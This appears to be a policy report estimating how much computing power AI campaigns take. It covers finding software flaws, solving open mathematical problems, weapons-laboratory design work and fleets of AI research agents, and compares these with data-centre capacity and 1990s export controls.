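The cost per flaw depends on how many reported flaws are genuine, and people had checked only a small share of the reports. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its contractors had reviewed 198 reports. They gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases, and Anthropic used this result to estimate that the model had found thousands of other serious flaws. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in critical software, later produced a larger sample. Techzine reports that outside security firms checked 1,752 of 23,019 findings and judged 90.6 per cent of those they checked valid.

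Critics think this rate makes the results look better than they are. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security vendor VulnCheck, counted 37,966 reported findings by November, of which developers had fixed only 217. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* adds that Anthropic had entered 7,349 of the findings in its public ledger, marked 1,654 of those as duplicates, and withdrawn another 419. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity.

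*Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, argues that part of this criticism goes too far. The public ledger covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported itself, not those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Some partners have announced good results. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and Cloudflare told Anthropic that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. But these partners work closely with Anthropic, and Anthropic itself made Cloudflare's assessment public.

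The disagreement has a limited effect on the estimate of compute per flaw. The campaign's total compute would stay the same, but it would yield fewer flaws. Removing the duplicates and withdrawn entries from the ledger would raise the compute per flaw by a factor of about 1.4, and applying Stenberg's rejection rate would raise it by a factor of 2.3.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic ran the trials itself, and its average results may depend on a few easy targets. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, cites a test in Anthropic's documentation in which Mythos Preview's success rate falls from 72.4 to 4.4 per cent without the two most exploitable flaws. If the rate fell as sharply in other tests, a success on a typical target would take about 16 times as much compute as the headline rate implies.

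Outside tests support Anthropic's claims about ability better than its claims about cost. AISI's results show that Mythos Preview can carry out long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of a rival's models on real software and hardware. Success on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any challenge at the highest level. But no outside group has repeated the OpenBSD search and published the cost, so the $20,000 figure comes only from Anthropic.

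### Would a smaller model do?

If cheap models find the same flaws, the estimates above are too high. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model matched Mythos Preview when its users gave it more help. Defenders of Anthropic's result reply that the small models were looking at code already known to contain a flaw. Most of the $20,000 went on runs that did not find the 27-year-old flaw, and a test that starts with the flawed code avoids that expense. A fair comparison would have a small model search the whole codebase and would include the cost of every false alarm.

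AISI's tests of openly available models give each side some support. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks that both models solved every time. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. Yet GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. A cheap model can greatly reduce the cost of work it can do, but AISI's results do not show that more tokens would get it past the steps where it stalled.

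A programme could use a cheap model for a first pass over all 10,000 codebases and an expensive one for the most promising parts. The table's lower costs, between $140 and $2,000 per codebase, would then be more realistic than $20,000, unless the cheap model missed many of the flaws worth finding.

### Checking and repairing the flaws

Defenders are likely to run short of people before they run short of chips. By 8 October 2026, six months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 of them by hand. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Repairs are even slower. Techzine reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

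The larger programme would make this backlog much bigger. Anthropic's open-source scan produced about 23 findings per project, so 10,000 codebases would yield around 230,000. Anthropic manually reviewed a thousand findings a month over those six months, and at that rate checking them all would take 19 years. A defender would therefore gain almost nothing by finishing the search in one month instead of twelve.

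Automation could relieve some of the pressure. A 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested systems that find and repair flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the seven finalists found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at $152 per fix. At that price, 230,000 patches would cost $35 million, much less than the search. But the organisers had planted the flaws and could check the answers, while the maintainer of a real project still has to check that a patch doesn't break anything else.

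An attacker has much less checking to do, because a few good flaws may be enough and the attacker doesn't have to repair them. Software can also do much of the checking, since many serious flaws are memory errors, which standard tools can confirm automatically. Carlini and colleagues found no false positives in FFmpeg with such a tool, and all 112 Firefox flaws that the older Opus 4.6 reported were genuine. An attacker also doesn't need an expert to confirm an exploit that works on a test machine. Automatic checks are weaker for logic errors, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, because these may not crash the program. An attacker looking for logic errors would need more expert time, or more compute to have models test one another's claims.

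## How much compute does one hard research problem take?

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a test in which five AI models each tried 68 unsolved mathematical problems, with up to $300 of computing per problem. The best model solved two. After further attempts it had solved five, and the bill had risen to more than $220,000. That sum would buy at most about 63,000 GPU-hours, which OpenAI's serving fleet at the end of 2025 could supply in a little over four minutes.

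### Sixty-eight open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on 68 problems from the collected questions of Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the questions, chose the 68 from the 652 that were still open. He picked only problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Each model worked without human help or internet access, but had a computer algebra system and 476,000 mathematics papers. It had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. An attempt ended when the model succeeded, had spent $300 or had worked for 72 hours.

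A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved one problem for $218 in 15 hours and another for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At $300 for each of 68 attempts, Astra's two solutions cost about $10,000 apiece.

The run used more compute than that. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated the spending using the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost less than $300 at the true prices, but the whole run probably cost closer to $37,000 than to the $20,000 they give.

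Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. The table combines these with the original run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
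| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest of Erdős's questions still open. Astra's cheaper solution to it cost about as much as renting five H100s for a day.

The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 together, 2 per cent of the total. Most of the rest went on failed attempts, including 172 at 56 other problems, none of which was solved. The total comes to about $44,000 for each of the five solved problems. As with the search of OpenBSD, the cost of a successful run is a poor guide to the cost of the whole effort.

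### What OpenAI disclosed about its own results

The best-known results of 2026 came from AI companies, which usually publish their successes without reporting their failures or how much compute they used. OpenAI's largest reported effort, on the Navier–Stokes equations, is a partial exception. These equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that this can happen, and published a Lean version of the proof.

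According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group of agents that found the proof had about 10,000 running at once. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems in the effort, including the other open Millennium problems.

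Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million. At that rate, the tokens used for the Navier–Stokes work cost $6.5 million, and the work took at most 1.9 million GPU-hours, which OpenAI's serving fleet provides in about two hours. That much computing, spread evenly over 88 hours, would have used 21,000 H100s, 2.4 per cent of the fleet, and drawn 27 megawatts.

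A calculation from chip speeds gives a similar answer. The agents produced about 410,000 tokens a second, or 41 each if the group of 10,000 wrote them all. In Epoch AI's model of the world's Blackwell chips, each chip running Kimi K2.6 produces 150 tokens a second with very long contexts. At that speed, the job would need 2,700 Blackwell chips, or about 6,800 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI's model takes four times as much chip time per token, as GPT-5.5 seems to, the job would need 27,000 H100-equivalents. Neither method is precise, because the unreleased model may be much more expensive to run than Astra and the price estimate leaves out the tokens the agents read.

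The effort also had help that its compute figures don't measure. OpenAI's researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups. They had started the effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on related equations with an Anthropic researcher, publicly questioned whether OpenAI had taken its direction from their work. OpenAI denies seeing the work, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. A problem that nobody is known to be close to solving might need far more compute.

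OpenAI's smaller results seem to have taken much less compute. In the same effort, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. If those agents also wrote 41 tokens a second, they produced about 740 million tokens, worth $37,000 at Astra's prices. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, gives a total cost of roughly $2,000 for the tokens needed to find ten solutions. Willison (2026) reads the figure as $2,000 for each solution and notes that OpenAI did not report how many other problems it had tried. Even at $20,000 for all ten solutions, the serving fleet would have needed only about 24 seconds to produce the tokens. He also says that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to look for cryptographic weaknesses with Mythos Preview, which is equivalent to two minutes of the fleet's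 time.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results. They came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about three hours of "ChatGPT Pro thinking" compute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. This unit has no public price in dollars or GPU-hours because ChatGPT Pro is a subscription. At 41 tokens a second, a single chain of reasoning would produce about 440,000 tokens in three hours, which would cost $22 at Astra's prices. If Pro runs ten chains at once, each attempt would cost about $220, and 4,000 attempts would take the serving fleet 17 minutes. Even if each failure used ten times as much compute as a success, the whole evaluation would have taken the fleet less than three hours.

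These are guesses. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not release the prompts or the compute used for each problem. An independent panel set up to advise the company had urged AI developers to disclose both, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

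Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) adds that the company has not identified the problems its model failed to solve. Without knowing those problems and how much compute the model used on them, outsiders can't work out the average compute per solution, or tell whether the unsolved problems could be solved with ten times as much. The three-hour figure covers only problems the model solved, so it is a poor guide to how much compute a particular problem chosen in advance would need.

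### What a larger budget buys

A campaign to solve one chosen problem may need much more compute than the average. How much more depends on how the chance of success grows with compute. That chance often grows only with the logarithm of compute, as it did in AISI's cyber tasks, so each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by the same factor.

Such gains can take a lot of compute. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model had written as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve one puzzle, which his ten-year-old child could solve in a couple of minutes. Ord also said that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute, though this figure appears to describe training models rather than inference on one problem. Under such a rule, a thousandfold increase in compute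 would cut the error by only 29 per cent.

Epoch AI's extra attempts fit a logarithmic pattern, though two points cannot establish one. Raising the total from about $20,000 to $220,000, roughly a factor of eleven, raised the number of solved problems from two to five. If every further tenfold increase also added three, the results would be:

| Total budget | Problems solved | Cost of each extra solution | Time on OpenAI's whole serving fleet |
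|---|---|---|---|
| $220,000 | 5 | $67,000 | 4 minutes |
| $2.2 million | 8 | $660,000 | 43 minutes |
| $22 million | 11 | $6.6 million | 7 hours |
| $220 million | 14 | $66 million | 3 days |

The third increase buys no more than the first, but costs a hundred times as much.

Returns on a single problem can differ from the logarithmic pattern. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, doubling the number of attempts nearly doubles the chance that at least one succeeds, as long as that chance is still small. Astra solved problem 571 in one of three attempts. If its true chance was one in three, five attempts would give an 87 per cent chance of at least one solution. The logarithmic pattern can still appear across a set of problems if their difficulty varies widely. Suppose one group of problems takes about ten attempts each, an equally large group takes a hundred, and another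 takes a thousand. Each tenfold increase in attempts then solves one more group.

Someone with a single problem doesn't know which group it belongs to. After two to five failures, a few more attempts might solve it, or a million might not. If the 56 problems that Astra repeatedly failed to solve all had the same chance of success, their 172 failures together would put that chance below 1.7 per cent per attempt, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Epoch AI's attempts cost about $1,100 each on average, so the expected cost of the next solution would be at least $60,000.

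Some evidence that longer reasoning can greatly improve results dates from 2025, when OpenAI researcher Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that letting a model think for hours instead of minutes had given "surprising gains" on competition mathematics. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 180 times as many tokens as the estimate for the Euler problem, and it reached a result that mathematicians had failed to reach for decades. But the agents started from the Euler solution and switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through, so the extra tokens may not be the only reason they succeeded.

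Using a better model can also solve more problems than spending more on an existing one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists solutions to 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's October release. That is more than the 14 in the table for $220 million spent on Astra. The logarithmic curve therefore describes one model at one time, and a buyer may get better results by waiting, especially as prices are also falling.

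Ord's other objection to inference spending matters less for a single research problem. He points out that the developer pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model, so a system that might have cost $1 an hour could cost $10,000 an hour. Few businesses could use such a system routinely. But a proof only has to be found once, and 88 hours at that rate would cost $880,000, which a government or a large company could easily afford.

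### When more attempts help

All these calculations depend on being able to recognise a correct answer. In Epoch AI's test, a program compiled each submission outside the model's workspace and checked that it proved exactly the stated conjecture. A thousand failed attempts would therefore waste only compute.

Even after a proof is found, writing it in a form that a computer can check can be expensive. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier OpenAI result on the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. Astra may have found correct arguments for some of the 63 problems it failed to solve and run out of money before it could formalise them.

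Without an automatic check, people have to read the attempts. In the second round of First Proof, a test in which AI systems write ordinary mathematical proofs, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions on ten problems, with two or three referees per submission. At that rate, a thousand attempts at one problem would need 2,000 to 3,000 reviews.

Using another model as the referee only partly solves this. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and the referee accepts every correct proof but also one in twenty wrong ones. From a thousand attempts, it would accept one correct proof and about fifty wrong ones. Making ten times as many attempts would multiply both numbers by ten, so an expert would still have to read about fifty proofs for each correct one. A more reliable referee would help more than more attempts would.

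OpenAI's October release suggests that models have become fairly good at checking their own mathematics. Only 127 of the solved problems came with machine-checked proofs, yet *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports just three manuscripts withdrawn soon after the release, none of which had Lean proofs. thezvi argues that mathematicians eager to find mistakes would have found many more if the model's checking were poor. This evidence is reasonable but still weak, because many of the papers are over 100 pages long and experts may need years to check them.

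Outside mathematics, checks on results are often less reliable. Ding and colleagues cite the chemistry agent ChemCrow, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. They also describe A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose team reported that it had made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other researchers later questioned how the compounds had been identified. In such fields, a project may run out of laboratory time or expert attention long before it runs out of compute.

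### A campaign large enough to strain a fleet

Work on a single problem would start to compete seriously with customers for GPUs if it used, say, 10 per cent of OpenAI's serving fleet for a month. That is 63 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $220 million, a thousand times what Epoch AI spent on all its attempts.

No reported case comes near this amount. The Navier–Stokes work used about 3 per cent of it, and all the problems in the same effort used about 7 per cent. If the unreleased model needs five times as much compute per token as Astra, the Navier–Stokes work would have needed 12 per cent of the serving fleet for less than four days. OpenAI's fleet had also probably grown well beyond its 2025 size by then.

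OpenAI would have to run 10,000 agents for about four months to spend $220 million at the rate of the Navier–Stokes work. Spending it in 88 hours would take roughly 340,000 agents and roughly four fifths of the serving fleet. Whether so many agents could work usefully on one problem is unknown. They could make independent attempts, but extra chips would not speed up a proof that has to be built step by step.

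A much smaller fleet than OpenAI's would be enough for problems that need only reasoning, though problems that require training runs have different compute needs. A Chinese company with a fifth of the country's estimated chips would have about 400,000 H100-equivalents. If its model were as capable as OpenAI's, an effort the size of the Navier–Stokes work would take about 5 per cent of that capacity for four days.

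## How much compute does weapons-relevant design take?

Weapons designers have used computers since the 1940s, mainly to simulate physics. Simulation is not AI inference and can run on machines with no AI chips. Designers can now also ask a language model questions or train a specialised model on scientific data. These three uses take very different amounts of computing power, though public discussion often treats them as one.

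### Questions, specialised models and simulations

Asking a language model questions takes the least compute. An answer of 10,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, costs $0.50 at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens. If 100 specialists each asked 100 such questions every working day for a year, they would spend $1.25 million. That would buy at most 357,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 41 H100s running all year. OpenAI's serving fleet at the end of 2025 could do the same work in 25 minutes. This estimate leaves out the tokens the model reads. Specialists who handed whole tasks to agents might use ten times as much compute, or 410 H100s, which is 0.05 per cent of the fleet.

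A specialised scientific model learns from measurements or simulation results instead of ordinary text. Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, has used its supercomputer Venado for a model that predicts how and when materials fail, and reports promising preliminary results. Training such a model takes most of the computing, and each prediction afterwards usually takes far less than the simulation it replaces. Laboratories publish little about how much computing the training takes, but the size of Venado gives a sense of scale. Using the whole machine for a month would take 1.8 million GPU-hours, which would rent for about $6.5 million and is equivalent to two hours of OpenAI's serving fleet.

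A physics simulation typically divides an object into small cells and calculates how each cell changes from one moment to the next. It uses no trained model or tokens, and it usually needs more precise arithmetic than AI does, so H100-equivalents, which count 8-bit operations, are a poor measure of it. Electrical power allows a better comparison. According to TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, a machine at Sandia, another of the weapons laboratories, draws 1.1 megawatts and ranked 33rd in November 2025. The third laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, began using a cluster called Lynx in June 2026. It has 952 servers with ordinary Intel processors (Jamison, 2026, *Cornelis Networks Deploys Lynx Supercomputing Cluster at LLNL*). Livermore also has the much larger El Capitan, which Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* calls the world's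 fastest supercomputer.

### Commercial models inside weapons laboratories

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on a classified network. Researchers at all three weapons laboratories share the machine and use it to study, among other things, how nuclear materials age and how to guard against biological threats.

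Venado has 2,560 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. It ranked 11th on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in June 2024 and 19th a year later. The GPU in a GH200 has about the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so Venado has roughly 2,560 H100-equivalents, or 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's serving fleet. It would need 11 months to do what that fleet does in a day. TOP500 lists Venado's power draw as 1.66 megawatts, which probably leaves out cooling for the building. At the 1.3 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, it would draw 3.3 megawatts, twice the TOP500 figure but still less than 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts.

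A machine the size of Venado is still large enough for most of the campaigns described so far. It could supply the compute for the OpenBSD search in a little over two hours, and for the Navier–Stokes work in about a month. It is too small for a large standing workforce of agents, because it could run only about 1,200 at once if each used compute at the same rate as in the Navier–Stokes work.

Installing the model seems to have been harder than finding the chips. A Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* describes an OpenAI representative arriving at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and the model's weights in locked metal briefcases. Brandon Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that runs the weapons laboratories. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, he writes that an industry team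 spent most of a year loading its model onto Venado and ensuring it would work in a secure environment. Venado's chips had been in place since 2024. Once installed, the model runs on computers with no outside connection, and only the US government sees its output.

Williams also describes Aires Tide, a project that used AI and simulation to design a test vehicle rather than a weapon. The vehicle measures the conditions a weapon would meet in flight. Engineers gave an AI model their requirements, and it produced thousands of options, which simulations on El Capitan narrowed down. The engineers and the model then refined the remaining designs over several rounds, and people made the final choice.

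The language model's part in such a project could require little money or compute. If it wrote a million tokens for each of 5,000 options, the five billion tokens would cost $250,000 at Astra's price and take at most 71,000 GPU-hours. Venado could supply those GPU-hours in 28 hours, and OpenAI's serving fleet in five minutes. The token count is a guess, but a hundred times as many tokens would still occupy Venado for only about four months.

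The simulations could need much more computing power than the language model. If each of the 5,000 options took an hour on a machine like Sandia's, the simulations would take seven months and use about 60 times as much electricity as the model. The real ratio depends on how detailed the simulations are and how many options need simulating.

The laboratories are also buying machines that will run both simulations and AI agents. NNSA (2026) has announced two such supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. It expects to have both fully in service in 2027 and 2028. Because the machines will do both kinds of work, their total size will not show how much computing power the laboratories devote to AI.

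### The export controls of the 1990s

Governments have tried to slow other countries' weapons programmes by limiting their access to computing power. In the 1990s, the United States required licences to export fast computers, whose speed it measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1993, the Clinton administration raised the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. It also decided to review the controls periodically, and two of the resulting studies examined whether a government could still usefully control computing power.

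In the earlier study, *Building on the Basics* (1995), Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart concluded that the government could not effectively control exports of some computers, and tried to establish where the limit lay. According to GAO (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, they concluded that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would become increasingly ineffectual, damage the credibility of export controls and burden the computer industry. The study also found that many US national security applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. A threshold could therefore still restrict some important uses, but only if it stayed above the speed of machines that were easy to buy.

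The study provided much of the basis for the export rules that President Clinton announced in October 1995, which sorted countries into four groups. Civilian buyers in the second most restricted group could import machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Exports to the most restricted group, countries the government linked to terrorism, remained essentially prohibited.

Goodman and Wolcott then wrote a second study with Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), which contributed to further changes in 1999. It tested three premises on which the controls depended:

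- Some important security problems cannot be solved properly without high-performance computers.
- Countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
- High-performance computers have features that make effective control possible.

The evidence for the first two premises was incomplete. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not identified how countries of concern might use such computers for defence, or how fast the computers would need to be. Officials therefore could not tell whether a given threshold would stop a military project or only inconvenience civilian buyers.

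The history of nuclear weapons is also evidence that a country denied fast computers could still build them. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by the end of 1964, when the fastest computers did only a few million calculations a second, less than a thousandth of the 7,000-MTOPS threshold. Faster machines were still useful to later programmes, because they let designers examine more options and helped them maintain weapons without nuclear tests.

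The third premise became harder to defend as computers improved. In announcing the 1998 study, the Commerce Department said the technology was "evolving at an astounding rate". Buyers could also combine smaller machines. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. A limit on the speed of each machine does little to stop someone who can buy and link many slower ones, at least for problems that can be split efficiently among them.

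AI inference is even easier to split up, and it needs few chips for this kind of work. The 100 specialists in the earlier example needed only 41 H100s. A single Venado chip has a peak speed roughly 7,000 times the old threshold, although the two measures of speed differ slightly. A limit low enough to prevent such use would also cover a very large number of ordinary businesses.

An important difference from the 1990s is that a state that wants to use a closed AI model needs its weights as well as chips, or at least access to the developer's service. Developers can guard their weights and refuse customers, so access to the best models may be easier to control than a few dozen chips. This advantage disappears if an openly available model is good enough for the work.

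### Is compute the limit?

The US weapons laboratories have some of the world's fastest computers but still report obstacles that more chips would not remove. Siva Rajamanickam, who led a joint AI project for the three laboratories, told Homeland Security News Wire that commercial language models often answer the laboratories' specialised questions poorly because they never had access to the laboratories' data. The laboratories have therefore built their own prototype model, which they train at all three sites. Each laboratory keeps its data and shares only the model's weights, which the software averages after each round of training.

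Physical testing also takes time. Williams writes in War on the Rocks that the laboratories depend on the armed services' crowded schedule of flight tests. A model that produces a design in a day instead of a month saves little time if the design then waits a year for a test. Better simulations may help more by reducing the number of tests, but that would shift the demand for computing from inference to simulation.

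For people without state backing, practical skill may be the main obstacle. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), leading language models already outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Those tests do not measure hands-on skill, or whether a novice can get useful help from a model and apply it. In the paper's randomised trial of 153 novices in a physical laboratory, access to the models made no significant difference to the main outcome.

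The researchers registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results, which makes the finding more credible. They describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind. It suggests that having plenty of good written answers was not enough to make novices competent in the laboratory.

The trial is weaker evidence about compute, because it did not compare smaller and larger token budgets. With 153 participants, it could also have missed a moderate benefit. The models dated from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. The participants were novices, so the result does not show how much AI would help experts, who already have the practical skills and may know which questions to ask. An expert team might benefit much more from the same few dozen chips.

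Public evidence on state programmes is thin. The US government has named some of its machines and described one design project, but most of this information comes from officials and laboratories that want to promote their work. Other nuclear-armed states disclose much less. A secret programme might use AI more heavily than Los Alamos does, or might have found it of little use. The evidence supports a low estimate for inference, from a few dozen to a few thousand chips, but does not rule out a programme that runs far more agents or simulations.

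## How much compute do large numbers of AI research agents take?

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform for research and engineering. The developer has to keep chips running for agents like these all the time. Thirty thousand agents probably take between 1 and 6 per cent of a chip fleet the size of Anthropic's. A million would need roughly 600,000 to 2.4 million H100-equivalents, and the higher number is more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. These estimates don't include the chips needed for the agents' experiments.

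### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how heavily the company's research staff use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures cover most but not all agent use, and they count everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. For comparison, Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day.

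Spending had risen very quickly. Tunguz, a technology investor, reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the median researcher spent only $14 a day in late March, which would mean a fortyfold rise in under five months. This is an outsider's estimate, but OpenAI also describes the median researcher's use at the start of the year as modest.

OpenAI also measures running time. For every eight-hour day that a person in the research organisation worked, agents ran for about 25 hours (3.1 eight-hour days). That is equivalent to one agent per person running round the clock, or three during office hours. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than the staff worked.

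People still often have to intervene. Of the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one intervention. High-level planning makes up a very small share of what the agents write, while technical help and monitoring of training runs have grown. An agent that watches a training run may write little for hours, so its running time alone is a poor guide to the compute it needs.

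Anthropic's figure of 30,000 agents comes from a September blog post, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at "over 30,000". The company-wide total may be higher, because Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the platform the agents run on as Anthropic's most-used one, not its only one. In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

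The two companies' counts are hard to compare. If OpenAI's research organisation had 2,000 people, 25 agent-hours per person would keep about 2,100 agents running on average, a fifteenth of Anthropic's number. Anthropic may run many more agents, but its count includes engineering work and may include agents waiting for a test or experiment to finish.

### Two jobs done by teams of agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared their findings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that they worked for 800 hours in total and used roughly $18,000 in compute. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that there were nine agents, so each worked for about 89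 hours on average.

The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

The project cost $22.50 per agent-hour. At $3.50 per GPU-hour, that pays for 6.4 H100s per agent, or about 5,100 GPU-hours for the whole project. OpenAI's serving fleet at the end of 2025 could supply that in 21 seconds. The $22.50 includes compute for the experiments, which Anthropic doesn't report separately, so the agents themselves cost less than that.

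A larger finance project, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), used Claude agents to test whether the main claims of 324 papers held up under other reasonable methods of analysis. For each paper, the agents rebuilt the data where necessary, tried to reproduce the published result, listed the choices behind it and re-estimated the result under many combinations of alternatives, typically 192. A different agent checked each step. In an earlier study that Gao and Xiao cite, human teams needed 13 active days on average to reproduce a paper and check its robustness, even with the original data and code. At that pace, one team would need about 4,200 working days for all 324 papers.

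Suppose the agents needed 100 million tokens per paper, the limit AISI set for each simulated network attack. At AISI's estimate of $85 for that many tokens, all 324 papers would cost about $28,000 and take at most 7,900 GPU-hours, which OpenAI's serving fleet provides in half a minute.

A developer needs a large fleet for jobs of this size only if it runs very many of them at once. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would be enough for more than 3,000 teams of nine.

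### An estimate from spending

Converting OpenAI's figures into chips requires assumptions about how many people work in its research organisation and how much they spend on average. If 2,000 people spent an average of $2,000 a day, the total of $4 million a day would buy at most 1.14 million GPU-hours, or 48,000 H100s running round the clock. Those chips would draw 62 megawatts and make up just under 3 per cent of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

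According to the published figures, half the researchers use at least $600 a day and a tenth use at least $7,000. The average must therefore be at least about $940, even if everyone in the bottom half used nothing. If spending follows a lognormal distribution, a common pattern in which a few heavy users account for much of the total, the average is about $3,800. A staff of 2,000 would need 22,000 H100s at the lower average and 90,000 at the higher one. Half as many people would need half as many chips.

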